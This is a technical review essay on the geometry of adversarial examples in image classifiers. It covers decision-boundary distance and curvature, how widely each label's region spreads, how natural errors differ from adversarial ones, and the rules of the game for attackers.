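In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described adversarial errors as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find. They suggested that the set of errors might be "dense (much like the rational numbers)", which would explain why a search still finds one near almost every test image. They said they did not really know how often such errors occur.

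Every real number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, yet a number picked at random is almost never a fraction. A classifier that misclassified only fractions would therefore have zero test error but a misclassified point right next to every test case. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives this example and objects that nobody had explained why a deep network would learn such a strange rule.

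For an ordinary network, the analogy cannot be literally true. The network's scores change continuously with the input, so if a wrong label has strictly the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that point. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) accordingly treats each adversarial error as part of a connected region of inputs that fool the classifier in a similar way. Researchers still disagree about how large these regions are and whether they connect to one another.

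*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that the misclassified regions around an image are large. If a network behaves almost linearly near an image, any change will fool it if it is big enough and points at least partly in the direction that raises the loss. When the experimenters moved a handwritten 4 along one such direction, the network misclassified it over long stretches of that line. This experiment covers only one line through one image, but the paper also makes an indirect argument. Different networks often misclassify the same adversarial image, which would be a strange coincidence if errors occurred only at very precise locations.

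Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, making 100 noisy copies of each image at each noise level. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial change before the wrong label disappeared completely, so these errors were not isolated points. Correctly classified images were even more stable under noise. The regions also seemed to vary a lot in size. On ImageNet, the noisy copies of a given adversarial image usually either all kept its label or all lost it.

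In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found an average of about 44 perpendicular changes per image that fooled a fully connected MNIST network, each with an l2 length of at most 5. Random combinations of these changes, scaled to length 5, fooled the network 99% of the time. For a convolutional network, they found an average of about 15 such changes per image, and random combinations fooled it about 80% of the time.

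Paiton and colleagues found that this method changes the angles between the directions, because Tramèr and colleagues clipped the pixel values back into the valid range. In a check on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still perpendicular after clipping, so the counts are unreliable. The 99% figure does not depend on the angles, and it does suggest a broad region of errors. However, a distance of 5 is nearly four times the average distance at which Gilmer and colleagues found errors for an ordinary MNIST network.

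A high count of mutually perpendicular directions would not require a complicated boundary. A lemma proved by Tramèr and colleagues implies that if a flat boundary lies at distance d from an image, up to (r/d)² such directions can reach it within distance r. With d = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the maximum is 25 directions, each running mostly sideways but partly towards the boundary.

Shu, Xi and Kamhoua reached the opposite view in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions* (2022). They used six attacks to make many adversarial versions of a handwritten 1. For each attack, they built a box from the ranges of the pixels that varied most and classified 1,000 random images from it. The attacked network misclassified at least 78% of the images in four boxes and none in the other two. They concluded that the boundary is "highly fractured"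 and conjectured that the regions containing adversarial errors have a total probability of zero.

The experiment does not really support separate regions, because Shu and colleagues did not look for paths between the boxes. At least one of the two error-free boxes is partly a result of how they built it. They left the pixels that varied less at their original values, and when they restored those changes for this box, the network got nearly every image wrong. The conjecture may be true in the sense that real handwritten digits almost never fall in these regions, but the regions must have some volume because the network's scores are continuous.

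### The nearest boundary in 50 perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues avoided the clipping problem by making the valid pixel range part of the search itself. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and proceeded as follows:

1. Find the shortest change that makes the network misclassify the image while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.
2. Find the shortest such change that is perpendicular to the first.
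3. Repeat, keeping each new change perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.
4. For the subspace spanned by the first n changes, pick 100 random directions and locate the boundary along each by repeatedly halving an interval.

Computing the exact distances is infeasible for a deep network, so the reported distances are upper bounds. The experiments used an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, and repeating them on a larger architecture gave similar results.

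The search found all 50 directions for every image. The distances grew slowly and smoothly, with most of the growth in the first few directions. The published accuracies for the first ten directions are scaled by each network's accuracy on clean images. Undoing this scaling gives the number of images, out of 100, for which a given direction reached an error within a given l2 distance:

| Network | Distance | First direction | Tenth direction |
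|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 89 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.5 | 28 | 4 |
| Adversarially trained | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| Adversarially trained | 2 | 97 | 81 |

Adversarial training pushes the boundary several times farther from the image, but the boundary remains fairly close in many directions. For the adversarially trained network, the changes to the image became visible at about the 20th direction.

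Near many images, the boundary must be curved or consist of several surfaces, unless the search badly overestimated the distance to the nearest error. A flat boundary more than 0.1 away can be reached within 0.25 in at most six perpendicular directions. For at least 43 images, the ordinary network's first error was more than 0.1 away, but its tenth was still within 0.25. The same reasoning applies to at least 21 images with the adversarially trained network.

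Several surfaces are plausible because the nearby errors have different wrong labels. Adversarial training made the mix of labels more even for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50, but for only six in the larger design. Two errors close to the same image may therefore fail the same-label test for connection only because one is labelled "dog" and the other "deer", though they could still pass the any-label test.

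Between the 50 directions, the boundary usually stayed close too, although in some slices it ran much farther out. But Paiton and colleagues left out every random direction in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. In some subspaces, this excluded up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one, so the averages cover only the directions in which the network makes an error on a valid image.

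On MNIST this restriction matters more, because most pixels are already at or near their limits. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. The errors it found mostly lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the edge of the valid range. These regions could well be separate from one another within the valid range, even if they join into one large region outside it.

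### How the boundary curves

The curvature of a surface in a given direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best, so a flat surface has a curvature of zero. A decision boundary in CIFAR-10's input space has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each perpendicular direction along the surface. In Paiton and colleagues' convention, a positive curvature means the boundary bends around the image, like the inside of a bowl, and a negative one means it bends away.

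Each of the first ten boundary points measured for each of 50 images had both positive and negative curvatures, so the boundary is shaped more like a saddle than a bowl. The boundary curved more strongly in the directions the search had found than in random ones, and more between an image and its adversarial errors than between two test images. For the ordinary network, the average curvature near images tended to be negative. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially close to the images. Training method affected both distance and curvature more than the network's design or accuracy did.

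Earlier measurements of curvature may be less reliable. Paiton and colleagues tested older formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, where every principal curvature is 1, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by about 150 on average, and one from Poole and colleagues was off by 0.1. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the older formulas may have been right for the cases their authors studied.

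The negative average helps explain why random noise causes so few errors. For one test image, the boundary was only 0.093 away on average along random directions in the 50-dimensional subspace. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves an image by about 0.35 within any subspace of that size, so it would often cause an error if only those 50 directions mattered. But the network that Ford and colleagues tested misclassified only 1.7% of the copies of one image with this much noise, even though the nearest known error was 0.12 from that image.

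The noise also moves the image in the other 3,022 directions, and if the boundary bends away in most of them, these movements take the image away from the errors. This explanation is tentative because the two results come from different networks and images. An easy check would be to measure the error rate in noise on the networks that Paiton and colleagues used.

### What a nearby boundary rules out

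Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the ideas that adversarial errors are isolated and that they come from sharp spikes in the boundary. The first conclusion holds against Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of these errors to the rational numbers. But it does not contradict their claims that the errors have a low probability and that random sampling rarely finds them, because a 50-dimensional subspace is a tiny part of a 3,072-dimensional space and random noise almost never points along it.

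The evidence against spikes is good but incomplete, because 100 random directions cover a 50-dimensional subspace very thinly. The nearest neighbor of any given direction is typically about 70 degrees away, so a narrow spike, or a narrow gap between errors, could easily lie between them.

Such gaps could separate the errors from one another. If a thin wall of correctly labelled inputs ran through an image to the edges of the valid range, the boundary would look close in nearly every random direction, but the errors on the wall's two sides would not be connected. One could check for such a wall by taking pairs of the 50 errors around an image and searching for a path between each pair that passes only through misclassified inputs. The changes to the image are so small that the true label would not be in doubt.

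The networks classified all 100 images correctly, so the study describes only the inputs around correctly classified images. An equivalent search around natural errors would show whether other errors or correctly classified inputs surround them.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured the total size of the boundary instead of its distance. They drew random points from a chosen region and used a quick attack to count how many lay within a small distance of the boundary. If that distance is small enough, the share of these points is proportional to the size of the boundary in the region. More accurate convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 had smaller boundaries, but the pattern was less stable for fully connected networks.

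This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that networks with fewer pieces along lines between images have a smaller gap between training and test error. But the size of a boundary does not determine the number of pieces. For example, one sphere of radius 1 has the same surface area as four spheres of radius ½.

### How widely one label spreads

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the whole input space rather than the surroundings of single images. For each label, they considered the set of all inputs to which the network assigns that label with probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they started from an image whose coordinates were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They then changed the image step by step, clipping its values to the valid range, until the label's probability passed 0.9.

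They estimated the dimension of the set from up to a million such samples in two ways. The first estimate, the participation ratio, measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal axes, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The second estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to its second nearest, r₂. In a d-dimensional set, r₂/r₁ exceeds a value m with probability m⁻ᵈ, so in high dimensions the two distances are nearly always very similar. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, and with too few samples it underestimates the dimension.

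For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For the real photographs in a class, the two numbers were about 10 and 20. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same pattern, with a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The pattern also appeared in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The set of images that CLIP matched to a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

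Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network confidently gives each label to exponentially many images that people would not. This seems right, since the samples from the ordinary network look like static. But their participation ratio of 3,060 was bound to be close to that of pure static, which is about 3,063 when measured with a million samples, because the search began with static and hardly changed it before the network became confident. The estimate instead shows that almost every image of static has an input very near it that the network confidently labels "cat", and others that it confidently labels "truck" or "frog".

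The participation ratio is also a different kind of dimension from the one used in the previous section's topological argument. In the topological sense, every set of this type has the full 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is, because the network's scores are continuous. The set of all images that people recognise as a cat does too. Such a set can still have a low participation ratio if it is long in a few directions and thin in the rest.

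### Why a wide spread brings errors close

Salvatore and colleagues used a simple model to explain why a set with more dimensions should be closer to everything else. They replaced the set with a solid ellipsoid that has d dimensions, lies in a space of D dimensions, and is centred at a random point in the valid range. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is then approximately

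(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6 in each of those directions, and all of it counts towards the distance. In the other d directions, the random point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that.

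For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072, and Salvatore and colleagues drew the radii evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. With d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, close to the 512 expected between two random points. With d = 3,072, they report a squared distance of about 50. The formula gives only about 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Keeping the different radii gives about 52, which agrees with their number.

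The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while in an ordinary network the nearest error to a CIFAR-10 photograph is typically about 0.1 away. Real decision regions must come much closer to photographs than a smooth ellipsoid would, presumably because their boundaries wind through the whole space.

### Eighteen networks

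If this explanation is correct, networks that better resist attacks should have sets with fewer dimensions, and those sets should be farther from a random point. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from an ordinary one to some of the most robust available, and found both patterns. The squared distance from static ranged from nearly zero for the sets with the most dimensions to about 600 for those with the fewest. Distances from photographs were slightly smaller but followed the same pattern. A smaller test on ImageNet gave similar results.

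Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 or so for photographs. The ratio also varied between classes. In a network that withstood small attacks on 71% of test images, the sets for deer, dog and horse had ratios between 80 and 140, and some samples from them looked like the right animal. In a network that withstood such attacks on 43%, the ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the samples were unrecognisable even though the network labelled them confidently.

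The two predictions are not fully independent, because a link between distance and dimension is partly built into the method. The samples keep the high dimension of the static when the search barely moves it, but lose that high dimension when the search has to move it far.

The 0.9 cut-off also affects the networks unequally. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to photographs that they label correctly, whereas ordinary ones often give 95% or more. The sets for robust networks therefore leave out many photographs that those networks label correctly, and part of the drop in dimension may come from lower confidence. Setting each network's cut-off at its usual confidence on photographs would show how large this part is.

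### Why the dimension does not count the pieces

Neither dimension estimate can distinguish one connected set from several separate ones. For example, removing every point with one chosen coordinate between 0.495 and 0.505 from the full valid range of CIFAR-10 inputs splits it into two pieces, because any path from a lower value of that coordinate to a higher one has to cross the gap. Yet the participation ratio falls from 3,072 by less than 0.001. The neighbour method's estimate would barely change either, since it compares each sample only with its two nearest neighbours.

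A set of a huge number of tiny balls, scattered evenly through the valid range, would have nearly the same participation ratio as the range itself. With enough balls, the set would also be close to every photograph. So neither a high dimension nor a small distance rules out the original idea of many small pockets.

The paths that Fawzi and colleagues found from altered static to photographs provide some of the missing evidence. Their search succeeded for every pair, which would be unlikely if each label's region consisted mostly of scattered pockets. However, they used other networks and required only that the label stay the same, not that its probability stay above 0.9. Running their search between pairs of Salvatore and colleagues' samples would test whether the confident sets are also connected.

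## How natural and adversarial errors differ in position

Two errors in the same connected region can lie in very different places. Researchers have compared the positions of natural and adversarial errors by measuring their distances to the true boundary between the classes, to the network's own boundary, and to the data manifold (the thin part of input space where they assume realistic images lie). An image can be far from one of these and close to another. For example, a photograph of an obvious cat is far from the true boundary between cats and dogs, but it may be only 0.1 from a point that the network classifies as a dog.

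### A task with a known true boundary

Nobody can compute the true boundary for photographs, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, invented a task called Squiggles, for which a computer can find the right answer. Each input is a 60-by-60-pixel grey picture of a curve, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns a list of 1,200 random numbers, the picture's code, into the coordinates of a curve, then draws the curve and works out the correct label from the coordinates. Every code gives a picture on the data manifold, and a small change to the code moves the picture slightly along it.

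They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these pictures, each shown only once, and it classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. To estimate how difficult a picture was, they searched for the smallest change to its code that changed the correct label. They guided the search with a second network, trained on curves from a different formula, so that the first network's mistakes would not distort the distances. As in other searches of this kind, each distance is an upper limit.

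About 53% of the test errors were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, the smallest distance tested, compared with 6% of ordinary pictures. The crossing is hard to see in many of these errors, so a person might make them too.

Adversarial errors followed a different pattern. When Kindermans and Staats changed the pixels by up to 0.15 in l2, which is very hard to notice, the network's accuracy fell to 12.86%. The pictures they could attack were about as far from the true boundary as ordinary pictures. A picture with altered pixels usually has no code, so these distances must be for the original pictures, before the attack. Easy pictures therefore had adversarial errors next to them about as often as difficult ones.

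### Keeping the search on the manifold

Kindermans and Staats then let the attack change only the code, and recomputed the correct label afterwards. Even the most effective of the nine sizes of change they tried made the network misclassify only 5.2% of pictures, compared with 87.1% under the pixel attack. These errors were closer to the true boundary than ordinary pictures, though not as close as the test errors, and they look ambiguous to people.

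This drop may be overstated, because the researchers scored only the final picture from each attack. An attack can pass through a narrow band of errors, cross the true boundary, and end at a picture that the network gets right. Larger changes to the code did alter more of the correct labels, and past a certain size they also made the pictures easier for the network. A search that stopped at its first error would probably have found more errors on the manifold. But these extra errors would be close to the true boundary, so the difference in position would remain.

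### What training with noise changed

If adversarial errors lie off the manifold because the network was not trained on such pictures, training it on pictures from the surrounding space should remove many of these errors. Kindermans and Staats tested this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to the training pictures. This raised the network's accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. The successful attacks now started mostly from difficult pictures, and their distances to the true boundary resembled those of the test errors.

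They describe the noise as inflating the manifold until it includes the attacked pictures. That description is awkward in 3,600 dimensions, because a typical noisy copy is at a distance of 4.8 from the clean picture, 32 times the attack's limit of 0.15. Another explanation comes from the half-space relation that Ford and colleagues used, which puts a flat boundary more than 0.15 from the clean picture if the network misclassifies fewer than about 3% of copies with this much noise. A network that learns to handle the noise should therefore resist the attack whether or not the manifold matters.

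The benefit also shrank at higher resolution. At 120 by 120 pixels, attacks along the manifold lowered accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%. When the pixel attack was allowed the same average change per pixel as before, a noise-trained network classified 88.52% of pictures correctly. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, since the space around the manifold grows exponentially. They also expect that networks trained on an ImageNet-like dataset with more and cleaner data would still be open to attack. With only 32,758 training pictures, their network reached 89.35% accuracy on Squiggles, so the result depends on an amount of accurately labelled data that image datasets rarely have.

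### Adversarial errors that are ordinary mistakes

Kindermans and Staats built on 2019 work by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, who had made the same comparison with images of handwritten characters, clothes and faces. Stutz and colleagues trained generative models, which learn to turn short codes into realistic images. They searched for errors along the manifold by changing an image's code and generating a new image from it. They also searched without this restriction by changing the pixels directly. In a synthetic task with a known manifold, most of the errors found by changing pixels lay off the manifold.

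Stutz and colleagues classed adversarial errors on the manifold as ordinary generalization errors, meaning failures on new images of the kind the network was trained for. The reasoning is that the source of the data could have produced any image on the manifold, so a large enough test set might have exposed the same errors without an attack. Stutz and colleagues also reported that training on such errors improved accuracy on unmodified images.

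Later evidence for this improvement is mixed. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on errors found through generative models. Accuracy on clean images rose from 74.72% to 78.10% on ImageNet but fell from 91.80% to 78.93% on CIFAR-10. A poor generative model could explain the fall, because its images may be too unrealistic to help.

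The two-sphere task complicates the classification, because Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial errors on the spheres themselves that random sampling had not revealed. These are generalization errors by definition, but no practical test set would contain them. Kindermans and Staats reply that points on a sphere in 500 dimensions are not pictures, so calling a change to them imperceptible makes no sense. They add that the spheres never meet, so no true boundary runs through the data and no point is difficult because it lies near one. Each sphere is also a 499-dimensional surface, so an attacker who stays on it loses only one direction of movement, whereas photographs probably vary in far fewer directions than their input space has.

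### Why boundaries run close to images

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) explains why a network would put its boundary so close to the manifold. In this account, if all realistic images lay on a flat sheet in the middle of a room, the boundary between cats and guacamole would be a second sheet lying almost against the first, rather than a wall cutting through it. The second sheet dips slightly below each cat and rises slightly above each picture of guacamole, and these dents are the dimples.

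On this account, an untrained network's decision boundary starts in an arbitrary place. Training moves it just past the images the network misclassifies and leaves it roughly where it is near the others. After many such corrections, the boundary follows the image manifold closely, because small dents are easier to learn than a winding wall between the classes. Moving a cat image slightly off the manifold and across the boundary then produces an input that the network classifies as guacamole, although it looks nothing like guacamole.

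Measurements during training fit this account. Shamir and colleagues found that the average distance from 100 CIFAR-10 images to the boundary fell in the first rounds of training and then stayed roughly constant. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that the boundary moves towards natural images as training continues.

If this account is right, adversarial changes should also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues first tested this on artificial images made from codes with 128 numbers. For each attack, they divided the length of the change by the length of the part that ran along the manifold. This ratio is about 4.9 for a random direction. It was 18 and 33 for attacks on two curved manifolds, so those attacks were much closer to perpendicular than a random change. On a flat manifold the ratio was 1, because nothing led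 the network to use directions off the manifold.

For real images, the researchers approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They also ran some attacks only along the manifold and others only perpendicular to it, and compared the distances at which each kind succeeded.

| Dataset | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for the attacks | Distance along the manifold ÷ distance off it |
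|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

Shamir and colleagues see strong support for their model in these results, but most of the effect could come from chance. If the boundary is flat, at distance d, and faces a random direction, only about √(k/n) of that direction lies along a manifold with k of the space's n dimensions. An attack confined to the manifold must then travel about d√(n/k), or 4.9d for CIFAR-10. Only the CIFAR-10 result exceeds its chance value, and not by much. The experiments with real images therefore show that errors are closer off the manifold than on it, but not that the boundary runs parallel to the manifold.

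Some successful attacks along the manifold do not produce errors. In one example, the attack drew a loop at the top of a handwritten 7 until the network classified it as a 9, but the image also looked like a 9 to people, so the network was right under the error-region definition. The nearest real error on the manifold must then be somewhere else, possibly farther away.

### Evidence that attacks also work along the manifold

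Xiao and colleagues concluded that attacks along the manifold succeed more often than other attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 3.41% of images correctly under an attack through a generative model and 5.39% under a pixel attack. The gap was much larger for an adversarially trained network, which classified 8.51% correctly under the generative attack and 50.18% under the pixel attack. But for ordinary networks on MNIST and ImageNet, the pixel attack was stronger. The comparison is also uneven, because the generative attack limited the size of the change to the generative model's code and could alter the pixels much more.

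A fairer test restricted both attacks to the same l2 distance and the same number of directions. Attacks limited to the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images of a class vary most were more effective, reducing an ordinary network's accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for attacks limited to the 500 directions in which they vary least. Shamir and colleagues got the opposite result partly because their attacks off the manifold could use about 23 times as many directions on CIFAR-10 as their attacks along it.

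Five hundred directions is still a generous estimate of the manifold's dimension, and moving along them can produce images that would not occur as photographs. Generative models have a similar weakness, so neither method can establish that an error lies on the manifold of photographs. The Squiggles result is clearer for this reason, although it comes from a much simpler task.

### Natural errors that a tiny change corrects

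Naturally misclassified images may be close to the true boundary because they are difficult, and they can also be close to the network's boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* reports that misclassified images are significantly closer to the network's boundary than correctly classified ones.

Rozsa and colleagues tested 40 face networks, one for each attribute, on 1,000 training images. Of the 40,000 answers, an imperceptible change could flip 13,268 correct ones and fix 2,753 wrong ones. Those 2,753 were nearly 73% of all wrong answers, which implies about 3,800 wrong answers and 36,200 correct ones. Only about 37% of the correct answers could be flipped, so natural errors were roughly twice as likely as correct answers to lie within a tiny change of the boundary.

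After two rounds of training, 2,918 wrong answers could be corrected in this way. By the end of training, 1,639 of them were still wrong and correctable. The networks had learned to answer 1,048 of the others correctly, but almost as many new correctable errors had appeared. This fits a boundary that stays close to the images as training continues and passes on the wrong side of some of them.

These networks choose between only two answers, so any change to the input that flips a wrong answer corrects it. With 1,000 labels, crossing the nearest boundary may replace one wrong label with another.

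Even inputs that a network misclassifies with high confidence can be close to a decision boundary. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) compares the change needed to alter a prediction with the change expected from the network's confidence. An unusually small change can point to a mistake, apparently because the image also contains features that support the correct label. A follow-up, *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021), used this comparison to find confident errors at a higher rate than the classifier's confidence would predict.

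### Bridges between images of one class

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) hypothesize that adversarial errors lie on uncertain "bridges" between distant parts of a class's decision region. They started from the finding by Fawzi and colleagues that networks seem to form connected decision regions. If a few unusual cats lie far from the rest, a network that learns to label them correctly may have to stretch its "cat" region across the space between, forming such a bridge.

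Li and colleagues trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 and identified the training images that all ten misclassified. They then trained a larger network without those images and, for comparison, trained the same network on all the images and again with an equal number removed at random. The network trained without the misclassified images was the most accurate under a weak one-step attack, though slightly less accurate on clean images.

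Li and colleagues fairly call this an indirect verification, since they did not locate any bridges. If the difficult images lie near the true boundary or have wrong labels, removing them could make a network more robust simply because it no longer has to bend its boundary around them. One could check by removing images that are difficult but close to the rest of their class. If robustness rose just as much, bridges would not be needed to explain the increase.

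The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why adversarial errors are so common. Paiton and colleagues found them near every image they tested, in 50 perpendicular directions, and Kindermans and Staats found them near both easy and difficult images. To account for this, bridges between a few outliers and the rest of their class would have to pass close to nearly every image of the other classes. Nguyen and colleagues found a path of misclassified upright 1s, so bridges made of errors can exist, but most adversarial errors probably lie elsewhere.

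### Errors that several networks share

Another way to compare the two kinds of error is to check whether other networks fail on the same images. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, tested nine ImageNet networks, which misclassified 2.9% to 10.9% of clean images. PGD attacks against one of them, a ResNet-50, caused that network to misclassify 99.4% of images. The same altered images raised the error rates of the other eight networks by at most 4.2 percentage points, and one network's error rate fell slightly.

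Naturally misclassified images, by contrast, often fool many networks. Collins and colleagues attribute this to misleading context that different networks learn independently. For example, networks learn to associate sharks with the sea and so misclassify a shark on sand. Natural errors would then lie where the error sets of many networks overlap, while these adversarial errors lie mostly in the error set of one. The contrast depends on the attack, since *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had found that different networks often misclassify the same adversarial image.

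Collins and colleagues made artificial errors that resemble natural ones by steering an image generator towards pictures that mix two classes, such as a burger and a banana. Pictures made to fool a ResNet-50 into giving randomly chosen wrong labels also fooled the other networks 37% to 60% of the time. The supposedly wrong label may be correct for some of these pictures, since the method adds features of that class.

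They also compared the pictures with ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks get wrong, using a score based on image features where lower means a closer match. The pictures scored 77.3 when the wrong label was chosen at random, compared with 92.4 for an earlier generator-based attack and 94.7 for clean images. But they scored 95.9, slightly worse than clean images, when the wrong label was chosen to be similar to the right one. The resemblance to natural errors therefore depends heavily on how the attacker picks the label.

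Natural and adversarial errors can look more alike inside a network. In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) trained a linear classifier on the outputs of a network's last two layers to separate correctly classified images from a mixture of natural errors, adversarial errors, corrupted images and images of unknown classes. A random error received a more suspicious score than a random correct image about 97% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 94% on ImageNet. Low confidence could partly explain this. The result does not show that the errors are close together or connected in input space, because a network can respond similarly to inputs that are far apart.

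### How errors in different places can be connected

The dimpled account gives a simple example of errors that differ in position but share one region. In this example, an image's horizontal position represents what it shows, from an obvious cat on the left, through ambiguous pictures in the middle, to obvious guacamole on the right. Its height represents a change too faint to see. Real photographs have height 0, and the true label depends only on horizontal position. Below the cats, the network's boundary is at height −0.1, and the network labels everything under the boundary "guacamole".

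Every cat then has adversarial errors just below it, and together they form an unbroken layer. Suppose the boundary rises slightly above height 0 at one ambiguous cat near the middle, making that photograph a natural error. It is close to the true boundary, and a tiny upward change corrects it. A path can go straight down from it into the layer, then left to the adversarial error below the most obvious cat. Every point on this path is truly a cat but gets the label "guacamole", so the two errors are connected.

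A small change can break the connection between the two errors without moving either. Suppose the network labels only a tiny bubble around the ambiguous cat "guacamole", and correctly labels everything between the bubble and the layer below. The natural error is still on the manifold, near the true boundary and easy to correct, but no path of errors leads out of its bubble. Measurements of position therefore cannot settle whether natural and adversarial errors are connected. The experiments on Squiggles, generative models and faces all measured position. Li and colleagues were interested in connection but measured accuracy under attack. Vrabel and colleagues did study paths, and found higher loss barriers on straight lines to adversarial images, but those lines connected the adversarial images to real images of the predicted class, not to natural errors.

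Squiggles would be a good way to test both at once. One could start from a natural error in which the curve does cross itself and gradually change its code to that of an easy picture with an obvious crossing. At each step, the program can confirm that the curve still crosses itself, while a search adjusts the pixels just enough to keep the network wrong. If the adjustments vary smoothly and stay too small to see, the result is a path of errors from a difficult picture to an easy one. Such a path seems likely for the ordinary network, because the pixel attack succeeded on most pictures, but much less certain for the noise-trained network, because few easy pictures still have an error nearby.

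## The argument from connected errors to defences

Ford and colleagues based their conclusion about defences on the single pair of errors in the "elephant" slice. They stated the conclusion in terms of content-preserving perturbations, a term from a list of rules for attackers that Gilmer, a co-author of the paper, had helped write the year before.

### What an attacker may do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attacks by what the attacker may feed to the classifier and looked for a realistic case of each kind:

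| Rule | Starting image | What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | A copy that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | Any altered version that still shows the same thing | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
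| Content-constrained input | Free choice | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam |
| Unconstrained input | Free choice | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

Suppose someone wants to harass a particular person by posting a compromising picture on a website that runs an automatic image filter. The victim must remain recognisable, so the uploader cannot swap in another picture. But the altered picture does not have to pass for the original, so the uploader can crop it, tint it or scribble on the background. Pirates who stream boxing matches have even more freedom, because their viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with bad cropping.

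Most research on defences used a different rule. In more than fifty papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only up to a limit in some norm. This resembles the rule about indistinguishable changes only loosely, because shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but, for most images, is a large change in any of the usual norms.

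### The argument in steps

Ford and colleagues gave their conclusion in a single sentence under the slice. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. A content-preserving change can move an image as far as the distance between unrelated images.
2. Classifiers make errors on images that have changed this much.
3. Some of these errors belong to the same connected component as natural errors.
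4. Therefore, a defence against all content-preserving changes must remove all errors out to the distance between unrelated images.

On a modest reading, the conclusion is that a defence has to work at these distances, but only for images that still show the original content. This follows from the first two premises alone. Even all three premises together do not imply the strong reading, that a defence has to remove every error within these distances, whatever the image shows.

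### How far a harmless change can move an image

Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 in every coordinate doesn't change what it shows. If no value starts above 0.9, the picture moves 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, in l2. That is about three times the 1.74 that the usual 8/255 limit allows.

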